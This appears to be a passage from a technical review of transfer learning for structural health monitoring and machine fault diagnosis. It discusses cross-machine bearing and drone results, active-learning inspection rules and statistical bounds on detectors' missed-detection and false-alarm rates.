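These results favour methods with few settings. In the tests by Lalou and colleagues, simple linear transformations did best on average. One of them matches correlations, much as the variant of normal condition alignment (NCA) does. Transfer component analysis (TCA) had the worst average rank of the 20 methods when the researchers chose its settings without target labels. An engineer who needs a more flexible method can tune it on transfers between labelled sources, as Poole and colleagues did with five simulated structures.

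### Bearings on different machines

*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one large model for ten public bearing datasets. The model is built around a language model and combines vibration signals with a written description of the machine and its operating conditions. It scored 99.4% on a mixture of the ten datasets, but this is a poor guide to how it would do on a new machine. When it was tested on a machine absent from training, its accuracy was below 50% in every case but one, where it reached 63%.

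On one unseen machine, five labelled samples for each class raised accuracy from 20% to 96%. To collect these samples, an owner would need the machine to have already had every type of fault. The gain may also include leakage, because if the labelled samples come from the same bearings as the test samples, the model can learn to recognise those bearings. The same risk applies to a bridge if an engineer corrects a detector with a few labelled readings and then tests it on other readings from the same week and the same crack.

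*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* tested the harder case, in which the target has only healthy data. The source and target bearings differed in type and load but ran on the same rig at the same speed. The adapted network had a higher average F1 score than four other transfer methods, but this result comes from one pair of bearings, each run to failure once. The paper also shows that its training method can limit false alarms on the target's healthy data but cannot control how many of the target's faults are missed.

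Recent work on wind turbines has concentrated on normal behaviour. *Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning* (2025) shares models of power output between turbines, much as the hierarchical model of offshore turbines shares estimates of stiffness. In both cases, any benefit would be to novelty detection.

### Unbalance in a rotor

Junqueira, Umezu and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift Aware Neural Networks for Unbalance Characterization in Rotating Systems*, estimated how much unbalanced mass a rotating disk carried, from 0 to 10.8 g. The source was a laboratory shaft running alone, and the target was the same shaft connected by a belt to a second one, which added its own vibration. To align the source and target, they added the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the network's training loss. The table gives the typical error with the second shaft balanced.

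| Shaft speed | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 rpm | 18.2 g | 1.9 g |
| 1,000 rpm | 5.9 g | 0.3 g |

The improvement is large partly because the baseline is weak. Based on the reported figures, always guessing the average mass would give an error of about 3.9 g, so the network without adaptation did worse than a constant guess. The result at 500 rpm is weaker because the force from an unbalanced mass grows with the square of the speed.

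The source and target are one machine in two conditions, so the result is not a transfer between machines. Each combination of mass and speed is a single run of about ten minutes, which the team cut into one-second windows. For three of the five masses, windows from the same run are in both the training and test sets, which is leakage. The team left the other two masses out of training, which is a better test, but tuned the network on a validation set that included them.

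### Propeller damage on drones of different sizes

The clearest recent result on machines uses physics instead of matching the source and target data distributions. In *Propeller Damage Detection*, Torre, Pose and Giribet (2025) trained a neural network to recognise a chipped propeller from a drone's standard motion sensors. The source was a 1.5 kg drone with four propellers, and the target was a larger one weighing 2.1 kg. They created the damage by cutting about 10% off one blade.

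A hovering drone's vibration peaks at the rotation speed of its propellers, which depends on its weight and the propeller design. The peak was at 83 Hz on the source drone and 57 Hz on the target drone. Torre and colleagues rescaled the target's frequency axis by 57/83 = 0.69 so that the peaks matched. This requires either a short healthy flight of the target or its weight and bench data for its propellers, but no flight with damage.

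Accuracy on the target rose from 95.2% to 99.1%, reducing errors from 22 to 4 in 456 one-second windows. The two drones shared no physical parts, and the adaptation used no data from the target drone when damaged, so the test matches the situation of an owner with a new machine. However, it included few flights and only one kind of damage. Three of the four errors were false alarms in about two minutes of healthy flight, so an operator would need to combine many windows before acting. Moving the battery, which changes the load on each propeller, reduced accuracy to 96.8% in one direction and 93.3% in the other.

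The method failed on a drone with six propellers, although that drone had the same manufacturer and flight controller as the source drone, and similar motors. The network gave every window the same label, whatever the state of the propellers. Adapting the data only switched that label between healthy and damaged. Torre and colleagues found that a chipped propeller disturbed the six-propeller drone less, perhaps because it was one of six instead of one of four.

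An owner with data only from healthy flights would notice the version that always reports damage on the first day, but would see no errors from the version that always reports "healthy" until a propeller broke. Torre and colleagues could detect the second failure only because they had flown the target with a damaged propeller.

### Checklist for reading a reported score

1. Find the physical unit that the researchers kept out of training. If the paper describes only a random split, or a split by load or speed, the score does not apply to a new part or machine.
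2. Count the separate healthy and damaged units in the test set. Thousands of windows may come from two or three bearings.
3. Check whether training and test windows come from the same recording or the same day. This includes any target labels used for fine-tuning.
4. Find out who chose the settings, features and alarm threshold, and with which labels. A method tuned on target labels shows what is possible, not what an owner without labels would get.
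5. Look for damaged target readings in the adaptation step, even unlabelled ones.
6. Compare the score with a classifier that always gives the commonest answer, a novelty detector, and a simple model with hand-computed features. Beating an unadapted network can be easy.
7. Look for the missed-detection and false-alarm rates at one stated threshold, not only accuracy, F1 or AUROC.
8. Check whether the damage developed in use or the researchers made it.
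9. Look for results on every pair of machines, including the failures. The drone detector would look reliable without the six-propeller test.
10. Treat a score near 100% as a reason to go back to the first item.

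## Using inspections to label data and correct the detector

Once a detector is running on the target structure, the owner can send an inspector to check the structure's condition. The inspector's findings provide labels for the readings taken around that time, and an engineer can use these labels to correct a poor alignment with the source structure. Visits cost money, so the engineer needs a rule for deciding which readings justify one.

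### Labels arrive in order

In active learning, the model being trained helps select which data people label. Sometimes it can select from a stored collection, such as photographs. Monitoring data arrive as a stream, however, and an inspector can establish only the structure's present condition, so the model has to select readings for labelling while they are current.

Inspecting a structure after every reading is impractical. *A sampling-based approach for information-theoretic inspection management* (Bull, Dervilis and colleagues, 2022) used 3,932 readings from the year of monitoring on the Z24 bridge, and labelling them all would have taken about 11 inspections a day. At offshore wind farms, difficult access limits the number of inspections, and in a factory an inspection can mean stopping the machine.

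Engineers can sometimes use inspections to label past readings. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* points out that if inspectors find a structure sound in March and again in September, and nobody repaired it in between, then it was sound throughout. The engineer can then label all six months of readings as healthy. If inspectors find a crack in September, the labels for the readings in between stay uncertain. If they miss a crack in September, the engineer will wrongly label up to six months of readings as healthy.

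### Entropy sampling

The commonest rule is to inspect when the classifier is unsure. Entropy measures how unsure it is:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … )

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible conditions. Entropy is 0 when one condition has all the probability. It is highest, at log *C*, when all *C* conditions are equally likely, so dividing by log *C* gives a score from 0 to 1. Here are two invented predictions, using natural logarithms:

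| Prediction | Healthy | Settled pier | Cracked girder | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Unsure | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.347 + 0.359 + 0.150 = 0.86 | 0.78 |

Bull and colleagues use the score as the probability that the software requests an inspection, so the confident prediction leads to a visit 10% of the time and the unsure one 78% of the time. They also include a class for conditions that nobody has yet seen on the structure. Without it, the classifier can still give a confident label to a reading far from every known group.

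On Z24, this rule selected an average of 118 readings for labelling, 3% of the total. The resulting classifier was 95.3% accurate at telling normal, cold and damaged conditions apart, compared with 97.2% when every reading was labelled. After inspections during the first hard frost, the rule triggered fewer visits in later cold weather, whereas a novelty detector would have kept raising alarms.

Even so, 118 visits in a year is about one every three days. At one reading a day, a detector that consistently gives a 98% probability that a bridge is healthy would trigger about 37 visits a year. To trigger only one, that probability would have to be about 99.97%.

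### Treating the alignment as a first estimate

In their 2025 work on active transfer learning, Poole and colleagues combined entropy sampling with normal condition alignment (NCA). They treat the NCA mapping as a prior, which is a first estimate with a stated uncertainty that later data can revise. The method works as follows:

1. Align the healthy readings of the two structures with NCA. For each feature, this gives a shift and a scale, which is the source's standard deviation divided by the target's.
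2. Set a range of plausible values around each scale and shift. Allow a rotation as well, which mixes the features, with a first estimate of zero.
3. Train one classifier for both structures, using all the source labels and any target labels. The classifier is a relevance vector machine, which labels a reading by its similarity to a few reference readings.
4. For each new target reading, average the predictions over many plausible combinations of mapping and classifier. If the combinations disagree, the probabilities even out and the entropy rises.
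5. Use the entropy score as the probability of an inspection. Warm and frozen healthy readings count as one condition here, so that weather alone does not prompt a visit.
6. Add the inspector's label, recalculate the plausible ranges, and move on to the next reading.

All the reference readings come from the source structure, so the classifier can fit a labelled target reading only if the mapping puts it near source readings of the same class. Fitting the target labels therefore corrects the mapping.

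The same scale, shift and rotation apply to every condition, so a label for one kind of damage also changes the corrected readings for the others. This can improve the classifier on damage that the target structure has never had. It can also make the classifier worse if different kinds of damage need different corrections.

Poole and colleagues keep the scale positive, because damage should lower a frequency on both structures, and limit the rotation to 45° in either direction so that two frequencies cannot be swapped. Because of this limit, inspections cannot correct a pairing that was wrong from the start, as when the frequencies of the simple span and the arch are matched by order. The engineer has to pair the frequencies correctly beforehand, using the modal assurance criterion (MAC).

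### How a few labels change the mapping

The bridge calibrated on a few mild days shows the effect of the prior's width. Its healthy standard deviation was estimated at 0.025 Hz instead of 0.05 Hz, so the scale was 0.04/0.025 = 1.6 instead of 0.8, and the false-alarm rate was 10.6%. Suppose an inspector then confirms a crack, and the target's frequency has dropped by an average of 0.15 Hz across four readings. The same crack lowers the source's frequency by 0.12 Hz.

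Those readings suggest a scale of 0.12/0.15 = 0.8. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty is (0.04/0.15)/√4 = 0.13. Keeping the healthy means aligned and updating only the scale gives a weighted average:

new scale = *w* × 0.8 + (1 − *w*) × 1.6, with *w* = τ² / (τ² + 0.13²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior.

| Prior | Scale | Alarm limit on the target | False-alarm rate |
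|---|---|---|---|
| Before any damage labels | 1.60 | 4.94 Hz | 10.6% |
| Narrow (τ = 0.1), four labels | 1.31 | 4.92 Hz | 6.4% |
| Wide (τ = 1), four labels | 0.81 | 4.88 Hz | 0.7% |

Four readings of one crack correct the mapping almost fully under the wide prior but leave most of the error under the narrow one. With the wide prior, though, four unrepresentative readings would distort a good mapping just as easily.

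### Three laboratory bridges

Poole and colleagues tested the method on three arrangements of the laboratory kit that Giglioni and colleagues used for their model bridge. Each arrangement had three spans, but the pier positions differed between them. The names in the table refer to the lowest temperature tested.

| Bridge | Main span | Lowest temperature | Healthy readings above 0°C | Healthy readings below 0°C | Readings with 21.6 g mass | Readings with 64.4 g mass |
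|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1.56 m | −15°C | 179 | 138 | 19 | 20 |
| Cool | 1.37 m | −5°C | 129 | 54 | 10 | 17 |
| Warm | 1.29 m | Room temperature | 36 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The team laid wet fabric over the deck so that the deck would stiffen sharply when the fabric froze, as some concrete bridges do in freezing weather. They placed each mass at the middle of the main span, either on the centre line or to one side. They could not locate the lighter mass from the first two natural frequencies, so the classifier had to recognise three kinds of damage: the lighter mass at either position, the heavier mass on the centre line, and the heavier mass to one side.

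The readings arrived in a realistic order. The target was first healthy through changing temperatures, then carried the lighter mass and then the heavier one at one position. The team repeated this sequence for the other position, and ran the whole test 100 times with different random selections of readings. For comparison, they trained an active learner on the target's data alone.

Transfers between the cold and cool bridges started from 70 healthy target readings. The table shows the share of readings that each learner selected for labelling.

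| Transfer | With transfer | Without transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Cold to cool | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Cool to cold | 12.0% | 31.5% |

If the percentages refer to the 80% of readings used for training, the transferred learner needed about 17 and 34 labels in the two directions, against 39 and 90 for the learner without transfer. The learner without transfer was also given three labelled damage readings at the start, which its percentages leave out. The transferred learner's final score was as good in one direction and better in the other. It also did better before the target structure had gone through every condition, because a learner without source data cannot recognise damage it has no labels for.

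The reduction in labels needed seems real, but the scores are probably too high for both learners. The test readings came from the same short runs as the labelled ones, and some kinds of damage had only one or two test readings in each repeat. The percentages also would not apply to a working bridge, where damage is far rarer than the 11–13% of readings here.

The warm bridge was a harder target, with only 14 healthy readings at the start, so Poole and colleagues widened the prior from 0.1 to 1. At first the method did worse than NCA alone, because its damage predictions were little better than an even spread over the classes. A few labelled readings with the lighter mass then raised the average score sharply, even for heavier masses that the bridge had not yet carried. In the best tenth of runs from one source, the classifier got every test reading right.

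In the transfer from the cold bridge to the warm one, however, the worst tenth of runs scored below the learner without transfer at some stages. Poole and colleagues attributed this to poor initial alignment. When they repeated the tests with the narrow prior, the early scores were higher, but labels improved them less, and the final scores were slightly below those without transfer. The worst alignment hardly changed. Labels can therefore reduce negative transfer, but the effects of a poor initial alignment can persist after labels are added.

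### Why confident mistakes escape inspection

Entropy depends on how sure the classifier is, and a badly transferred classifier can be confident when it is wrong. In the earlier example of a crack classified as healthy, NCA mapped the cracked readings to 3.96 Hz, well inside the source's healthy group. Suppose the classifier is 99.9% sure that such a reading is healthy and splits the remaining probability between two kinds of damage. The score is then 0.008, and at one reading a day, the chance of an inspection in the first two weeks after the crack appears is about 10%.

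Reducing unnecessary inspections makes this worse. A classifier confident enough to request only one inspection a year on a healthy bridge will request them at the same rate after a crack that it can't distinguish from the healthy state. It therefore has about a 4% chance of requesting one within two weeks of the crack.

Inspections correct false alarms more easily than missed damage, because the owner responds to an alarm and the inspector finds nothing wrong. Most labels therefore come from alarms and doubtful readings, and few come from days when the detector confidently reported "healthy". As a result, even a long inspection record with no missed damage is weak evidence that the detector misses none.

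Transfer can add to the problem. A learner that starts with well-defined boundaries from the source structure makes uncertain predictions only near those boundaries, even if they are in the wrong place. Without source data, its predictions would be uncertain almost everywhere, which would trigger many inspections.

The labelled readings also stop representing the structure's usual conditions, which is called sampling bias. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* shows this on a simulated structure that deteriorated and was repaired several times. Its four conditions were about equally common, but about 80% of the labels ended up being for moderate damage. At first, guided inspections improved repair decisions faster than random ones. Later, decisions based on guided inspections slowly got worse, and random inspections led to better ones. On Z24, guided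 inspections also helped early on, but performance later declined slightly.

That classifier estimated how common each condition was from the labels, so a skewed set of labels skewed its predictions. It was also overconfident about readings unlike its training data and favoured conditions with few labels, so it could classify extreme damage as healthy if healthy labels were scarce. Switching to a relevance vector machine removed the decline and reduced the number of inspections, because this classifier's predictions are uncertain for readings far from its reference readings. Filling in missing labels with the classifier's own predictions helped in the simulation but led to worse decisions and more inspections on Z24.

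A relevance vector machine does not help when readings from a crack map into the middle of the healthy group, because those readings are close to the machine's reference readings.

### Random inspections and wider priors

The most direct remedy is to schedule some inspections independently of the detector. Of the cracks that the detector misses, one such inspection every five years would find 40% within two years of onset, assuming inspectors never miss a crack. This is too slow to meet a two-week deadline, but it can reveal a persistent fault in the mapping. Random inspections also provide fairer test data. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) shows that when a classifier is used to select which data to label, estimates of its performance from those labels can be too high or too low.

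A wider prior on the scale makes the detector less sure about readings that would count as damage under a different scale. For example, the cracked target reading of 4.95 Hz is 0.05 Hz below the healthy mean. NCA gives a scale of 0.8, and the alarm sounds when the mapped drop exceeds 0.10 Hz. The reading therefore counts as damage only if the true scale is above 2. That is practically impossible with a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Increasing the standard deviation to 1, while allowing only positive scales, raises the probability to about 15% and the chance of an inspection from almost zero to 60%.

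But 16% of healthy readings are also at or below 4.95 Hz, and most of the lower ones are even more doubtful, because a smaller scale is enough to classify them as damage. Until enough healthy labels narrow the range, those days alone would prompt about 50 visits a year at one reading a day. With a wide prior, inspectors find the hidden crack mainly because they go out much more often. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not tie the number of visits to a budget, so it could use up the money before any damage appears. An owner could hold back part of the budget for later years, when damage is more likely.

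### Inspecting according to the cost of error

Entropy measures uncertainty regardless of whether it affects a decision, so it can be high even when the likely conditions all call for the same repair. Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2021), in *On risk-based active learning for structural health monitoring*, instead inspect when the expected value of perfect information exceeds the cost of a visit. That value is how much knowing the true condition would improve the expected outcome of the decision. It is zero if the owner would do the same thing whatever the inspector found.

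In the earlier invented example, unaddressed damage costs €5 million, closing the bridge costs €500,000 and inspecting it costs €5,000. If the detector gives a probability *p* of damage, an owner who doesn't inspect chooses the cheaper of keeping the bridge open, at an expected cost of *p* × €5 million, and closing it for €500,000. With perfect information, the owner closes the bridge only if it is damaged, at an expected cost of *p* × €500,000. The value of the information is the difference between the expected costs without and with it.

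| Probability of damage | Value of knowing the condition | Worth a €5,000 visit? | Chance of a visit under entropy sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €4,500 | no | 1% |
| 1% | €45,000 | yes | 8% |
| 10% | €450,000 | yes | 47% |
| 50% | €250,000 | yes | 100% |
| 99.5% | €2,500 | no, close now | 5% |

At a 1% probability of damage, entropy sampling usually skips a visit that is worth nine times its cost. The same reasoning explains the results on Z24, where the cost-based rule almost never selected advanced damage for labelling because the right response was already clear. The classifier stayed poor at telling early from advanced damage, but the repair decisions were good.

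The rule needs more information than entropy sampling. The engineer has to list the possible conditions in advance, assign a cost to each outcome and estimate how likely the structure is to move from one condition to another. *Application of Online Anomaly Detection Using One-Class Classification to the Z24 Bridge* describes the need for these transition estimates as a constraint on the approach.

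The cost-based rule also depends on the detector's own probabilities. If a badly transferred detector gives a cracked bridge a 0.01% probability of damage, the information from an inspection appears to be worth only €450, so the rule never triggers a visit. Entropy sampling would occasionally trigger one. Owners who use the cost-based rule therefore still need random inspections.

In *Active learning for regression in engineering populations*, Clarkson, Bull and colleagues (2024) applied a cost-based rule to cutting tools, which leave a rougher surface as they steadily wear. They used a hierarchical model with full histories from four tools to decide when to inspect and replace three others. The rule led to five inspections, compared with ten on a regular schedule, and the paper reports a 37% saving in monitoring cost. One tool was replaced a step earlier than on the schedule, which wasted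 some of its usable life.

The team set the costs by hand and assumed, to keep the calculation manageable, that an inspection would not improve the model's predictions. The model needed at least four full histories to predict accurately. A factory can get these by wearing out four tools, but few bridge owners have even one similar bridge with a complete record from sound to badly damaged.

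## Estimating error on the target from few labels

Poole and colleagues point out that a target structure often has too few labels for conventional checks such as cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the labelled data and tests the classifier on it. But once inspectors have confirmed even a few independent cases of damage on the target, the owner can easily calculate an upper limit on the missed-detection rate, the share of damage cases the detector misses.

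### What a run without misses proves

Suppose a detector misses a share *p* of all damage, and an engineer tests it on *n* independent cases. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent cases, all caught | Upper limit on the missed-detection rate |
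|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A quick approximation for larger *n* is 3/*n*. The smallest perfect run that supports 90% detection with 95% confidence is 29 cases.

If the detector misses one case, the limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of no miss or one miss is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

One miss in 29 cases gives an upper limit of 15% on the miss rate. To bring the limit below 10% with one miss, the engineer needs 46 cases and has to choose that number before the test. If the engineer plans 29 cases but would add 17 more after one miss, a detector that misses 10% of damage has a 7.2% chance of passing, up from 4.7%, so the result no longer has 95% confidence.

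Good detectors often fail such a short test. One that catches 95% of damage has only a 23% chance of catching 29 cases in a row, and one that catches 99% has a 75% chance. An engineer who expects a few misses should plan a larger test that allows for them.

### What counts as a case

The formula assumes that the outcome of one case reveals nothing about the next. Ten readings of one added mass do not meet this condition. On the three laboratory bridges, each mass at each position gave only 5 to 10 usable readings. If the mass moves the frequencies well clear of the healthy scatter, the detector catches every reading, and if it doesn't, the detector misses most of them. A standard correction is

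effective cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two readings of the same damage. With *r* = 0.9, ten readings are worth 1.1 cases. Counting them as ten gives a limit of 26%, and counting them as one gives 95%.

Repeating the analysis with new random divisions of the data does not add cases either. Poole and colleagues used 100 random divisions to show how much the score depends on the division, but all of them used the same few masses on the same bridges.

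The unit to count depends on the claim:

| Claim | One independent case |
|---|---|
| The detector will go on catching this crack | A reading of the crack in different weather |
| The detector will catch other damage on this bridge | A separate piece of damage, with its own place and size |
| The method will work on the next bridge | A bridge that the engineer kept out of every earlier step |

For the next bridge, successful transfers to 29 out of 29 held-out bridges support the claim that the method works on at least 90% of similar bridges. The engineer has to define success beforehand, for example as catching every damaged state without a false alarm. Repeated transfers to the same bridge don't count as independent cases. *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* simulated 360 transfers but had only 20 different targets. If all 360 had succeeded, the upper limit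 on the failure rate would have been about 14%, based on 20 cases, not the 0.8% that 360 independent cases would give.

The statement also applies to the next bridge only if that bridge resembles the 29. Poole accounts for resemblance much as the expected-value calculations did, by fitting a curve to transfers between labelled structures. The curve predicts accuracy, with an uncertainty range, from a score based on the modal assurance criterion (MAC). An owner can use the curve to estimate the probability that a transfer to a new structure will reach a required accuracy.

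Poole fitted the curve to all 360 simulated transfers, which left none to test it on. For scores above about 0.77, the curve gave a probability close to 1 that transfer would help, but "help" meant an accuracy above 10%, which is what guessing among the ten classes would achieve. He notes that owners would need a way to tell whether the past structures represent the next one, and suggests limiting a population to similar materials as one option.

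### What healthy data can and cannot measure

An undamaged structure provides healthy cases every day, so the same formula gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. After 365 independent days without a false alarm, that limit is 0.8% a day, or about three false alarms a year.

Real days are correlated, which reduces the effective sample. Suppose that weather unusual enough to cause a false alarm lasts a week. A year then contains about 52 independent weeks, and the limit rises from 0.8% of days to 5.6% of weeks. That is still about three spells of false alarms a year, but each could last a week, so up to 5.6% of days could have an alarm. The sample is even smaller for rare weather. After five winters without a false alarm, the limit is still 45% of winters.

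Confirming a rate of 0.001% a day would take about 300,000 independent days, or 820 years of monitoring one bridge. An owner with 100 similar bridges could collect that many days in a little over eight years, but neighbouring bridges share the same cold spells, so the days would not all be independent.

A structure that has only been healthy provides no damage cases, so the upper limit on the classifier's missed-damage rate is 100%. A longer healthy record doesn't lower this limit, because the healthy data are the same whatever the detection rate, as in the earlier example of a crack that passes as healthy.

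### Substitutes for real damage

Adding a mass to the real structure as pseudo-damage is cheap and reversible, and it tests the whole chain from sensor to alarm. The first assumption to fail is that the mass changes the features as a crack would. This is roughly true on a simple span, where each mode bends most where it moves most, but not over the inner pier of a continuous deck. The deck can't move vertically there, so a mass has almost no effect, but it can bend sharply, so a crack can have a large effect. A detector could therefore pass every test with masses without being tested at one of the places where cracks matter most.

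Added masses are better used to check a computer model. On a 1,000-tonne simple span, 20 tonnes of concrete blocks at the middle should lower the first natural frequency by about 2%. If the measured drop is very different from 2%, the model has the wrong mass or mode shape, and its predictions about cracks are doubtful too. Blocks are better than a parked lorry because a lorry bounces on its own springs.

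**Simulated damage.** A model can generate 59 or 299 separate damage cases in an afternoon, but the bound then applies only to damage as the model represents it. The test is weakest when the detector was trained on data from the same model, as on the Méndez-Núñez Bridge, because the detector and the test cases then share the model's errors. Testing with a second, separately built model removes part of that problem. Poole cautions that an engineer who uses simulated structures to predict whether a transfer will work would also have to show that what holds between two simulated structures holds between a simulated and a real one.

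**Model-assisted probability of detection (POD).** This method measures the scatter on the real structure and takes the effect of damage from a model or from laboratory specimens. Take the target bridge with a healthy standard deviation of 0.05 Hz and an alarm set 0.125 Hz below the mean. Suppose the model predicts a drop of 0.04 Hz for every 10% of stiffness that a girder loses. Detecting 90% of cases then requires a drop of

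0.125 + 1.28 × 0.05 = 0.189 Hz

which corresponds to a stiffness loss of 47%. If the real drop is only 0.03 Hz for every 10%, the detector catches 63% of such losses instead of 90%. The slope is the assumption that fails first, and healthy data can't correct it. The calculation also leaves out the differences between cracks of the same size, which Xia and colleagues found to be the main source of variation in tests of fixed sensors.

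Damage on a similar bridge, or sister structure, is real, but it may affect the target differently. The cases are also a biased sample, since they include only damage that somebody found. If the monitoring system itself prompted the inspection, as at Vänersborg, the case can't show how often such systems miss a crack. Damage found in a scheduled inspection is better evidence, because the inspectors would have found it whether or not the detector raised an alarm.

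### Accuracy estimates without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy from the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its own predictions. The simplest, average confidence, takes the highest probability for each unlabelled target reading and averages them, so a mean of 0.9 gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that uses a threshold instead. The engineer sets the threshold so that the share of source readings with a confidence below it equals the classifier's error rate on the source. The share of target readings below the same threshold is then the estimated error on the target.

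Both methods assume that confidence relates to error in the same way on the target as on the source. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods of this kind commonly assume that only the distribution of the features has changed, and that a given feature value still means the same thing. That second assumption is the most doubtful one when a classifier moves between bridges. If the classifier gives readings from a cracked bridge a 99.9% probability of being healthy, average confidence counts those predictions as almost certainly correct.

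Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested a problem closely analogous to encountering a new type of damage. They trained image classifiers on some members of each broad category and tested them on others, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal in the category "animal". Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on most of the datasets, while average confidence fell by no more than 16 points in any test. One network was right 91% of the time on familiar kinds, with an average confidence of 93%. On new kinds it was right 61% of the time, with an average confidence of 82%, so using average confidence to estimate its accuracy would have given a figure about 21 points too high.

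When Su and colleagues degraded images of familiar kinds until accuracy fell as much as it had on new kinds, confidence dropped by 17 points on average, compared with 10 for the new kinds. A confidence-based estimate is therefore more likely to reveal a noisy sensor than an unfamiliar fault. Recalibrating the probabilities on familiar kinds narrowed the gap but did not close it. Accuracy fell least, by 7 to 13 points, on a dataset with thousands of training species in 25 categories, which suggests that a detector trained on many kinds of damage would lose less accuracy on a new one.

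The results are better when only the measuring equipment changes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence separately for each class, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They can then estimate the detection rate for each class as well as overall accuracy. Across 6,572 test settings, most of which changed how the images were made, the method cut estimation error on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with earlier methods. Replacing the sensors on one bridge is a similar situation, but moving a detector to another bridge is not.

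*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin et al., 2026) shows that confidence-based estimates tend to be too optimistic after a shift. The paper's alternative measures how far the detector's output probabilities are from the class proportions in the training data. It did better than the other label-free methods on measured radar echoes. Its weak point for damage detection is that it assumes the class proportions stay similar. If half the training readings came from damaged states and the target is sound, a perfect detector would classify every reading as healthy, and the method would estimate its error at about 50%.

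### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a few labels with many predictions. To estimate an average, such as the share of structures that are damaged, it computes

estimate = average label + (average prediction for all cases − average prediction for labelled cases)

Suppose an owner has 1,000 similar bridges and the detector reports damage on 30 of them, or 3%. Inspectors visit 100 bridges chosen at random and find damage on 5, where the detector had reported it on 4. The estimated share of all 1,000 bridges with damage is 5% + (3% − 4%) = 4%. The same formula can estimate the share of bridges with damage that the detector missed, if the prediction is the detector's probability of damage on the bridges it called healthy.

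The first assumption to fail is that the labelled cases are a random sample of the whole population, because labels on a single monitored bridge come mostly from alarms and doubtful readings. Even a random sample can contain too few damaged cases. If 1% of cases are damaged, 100 random inspections will find no damage 37% of the time, leaving no damaged cases to use in correcting a missed-detection rate.

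*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular version of the method that chooses how much weight to give the predictions, and shows that its developers' claim that it always improves on the labels alone holds only for large samples. With *n* labels and normally distributed data, it gives a smaller error than the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and true values exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.35 for 10. The paper also finds that the confidence intervals tend to be too narrow if the same labels are used to set the weight and produce the estimate.

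Monitoring creates two further problems. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the intervals are too narrow if the labels also helped to train the predictor, so inspection results used to correct a detector's mapping can't also be used to validate it. According to *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the intervals also become less reliable as unlabelled data accumulate while the number of labels stays fixed, as happens on any bridge with hourly readings and yearly inspections.

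### Conformal prediction after a shift

Conformal prediction makes a classifier return a set of labels, such as "healthy or cracked", instead of a single label. An engineer uses labelled readings to set a threshold so that the sets include the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each class extends this guarantee to each kind of damage. The guarantee assumes that the labelled readings and the future ones come from the same distribution, which fails when the labels come from another bridge.

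Han and colleagues measured the effect on tasks that recognise human actions or classify images, with a target of 90% for every class:

| Change from source to target | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people performing the actions | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| A different motion-sensing dataset | 50% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Clip art to photographs | 98% | 19% | 86% |

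When the images changed from clip art to photographs, average coverage looked acceptable even though predictions for one class were right only 19% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each class on the source data mostly fixed this problem, but it did not help when the sensors changed. Han and colleagues note that one could not tell from the source thresholds alone which would happen.

Target labels do restore the guarantee, and Han and colleagues calculate how many it takes. To cover *K* classes at 90% with 95% confidence, each class needs at least *m* independent labelled cases, where

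0.9ᵐ ≤ 0.05 / (2*K*)

This is the zero-miss formula with a stricter confidence level, because the guarantee has to hold for all the classes at once. With three conditions, each needs 46 cases. If a condition has fewer, the method includes its label in every set, which never misses that condition but gives the owner no information about it. If a kind of damage accounts for 1% of readings, collecting 46 cases of it through random inspections would take about 4,600 inspections on average.

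### Reweighting labels that the detector chose

Using a detector to choose which readings to label biases the sample. Statisticians correct this bias by weighting each label by one divided by the reading's chance of selection. A reading with a 50% chance counts twice, and one with a 1% chance counts 100 times. The error estimate is then right on average, as long as every reading had some chance of selection.

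An estimate that is correct on average is little help for confident misses. Suppose the crack whose readings each had a 0.8% chance of prompting an inspection stays undetected for 30 days, at one reading a day. In 79% of such months no inspection takes place, and the estimated number of missed days is zero. If one inspection takes place, the estimate is 125. No single month can produce an estimate near the true number, 30.

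Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, saw the consequences in credit card data, with 223 frauds among 142,404 transactions. They compared three methods that use predictions to choose labels with plain random sampling. The intervals should have contained the true fraud rate 95% of the time. When the methods labelled 2.5% of the transactions, about 3,560, the results were:

| How the labels were chosen | Intervals that contained the true rate |
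|---|---|
| At random | 92% |
| Guided, one transaction at a time in order | 82% |
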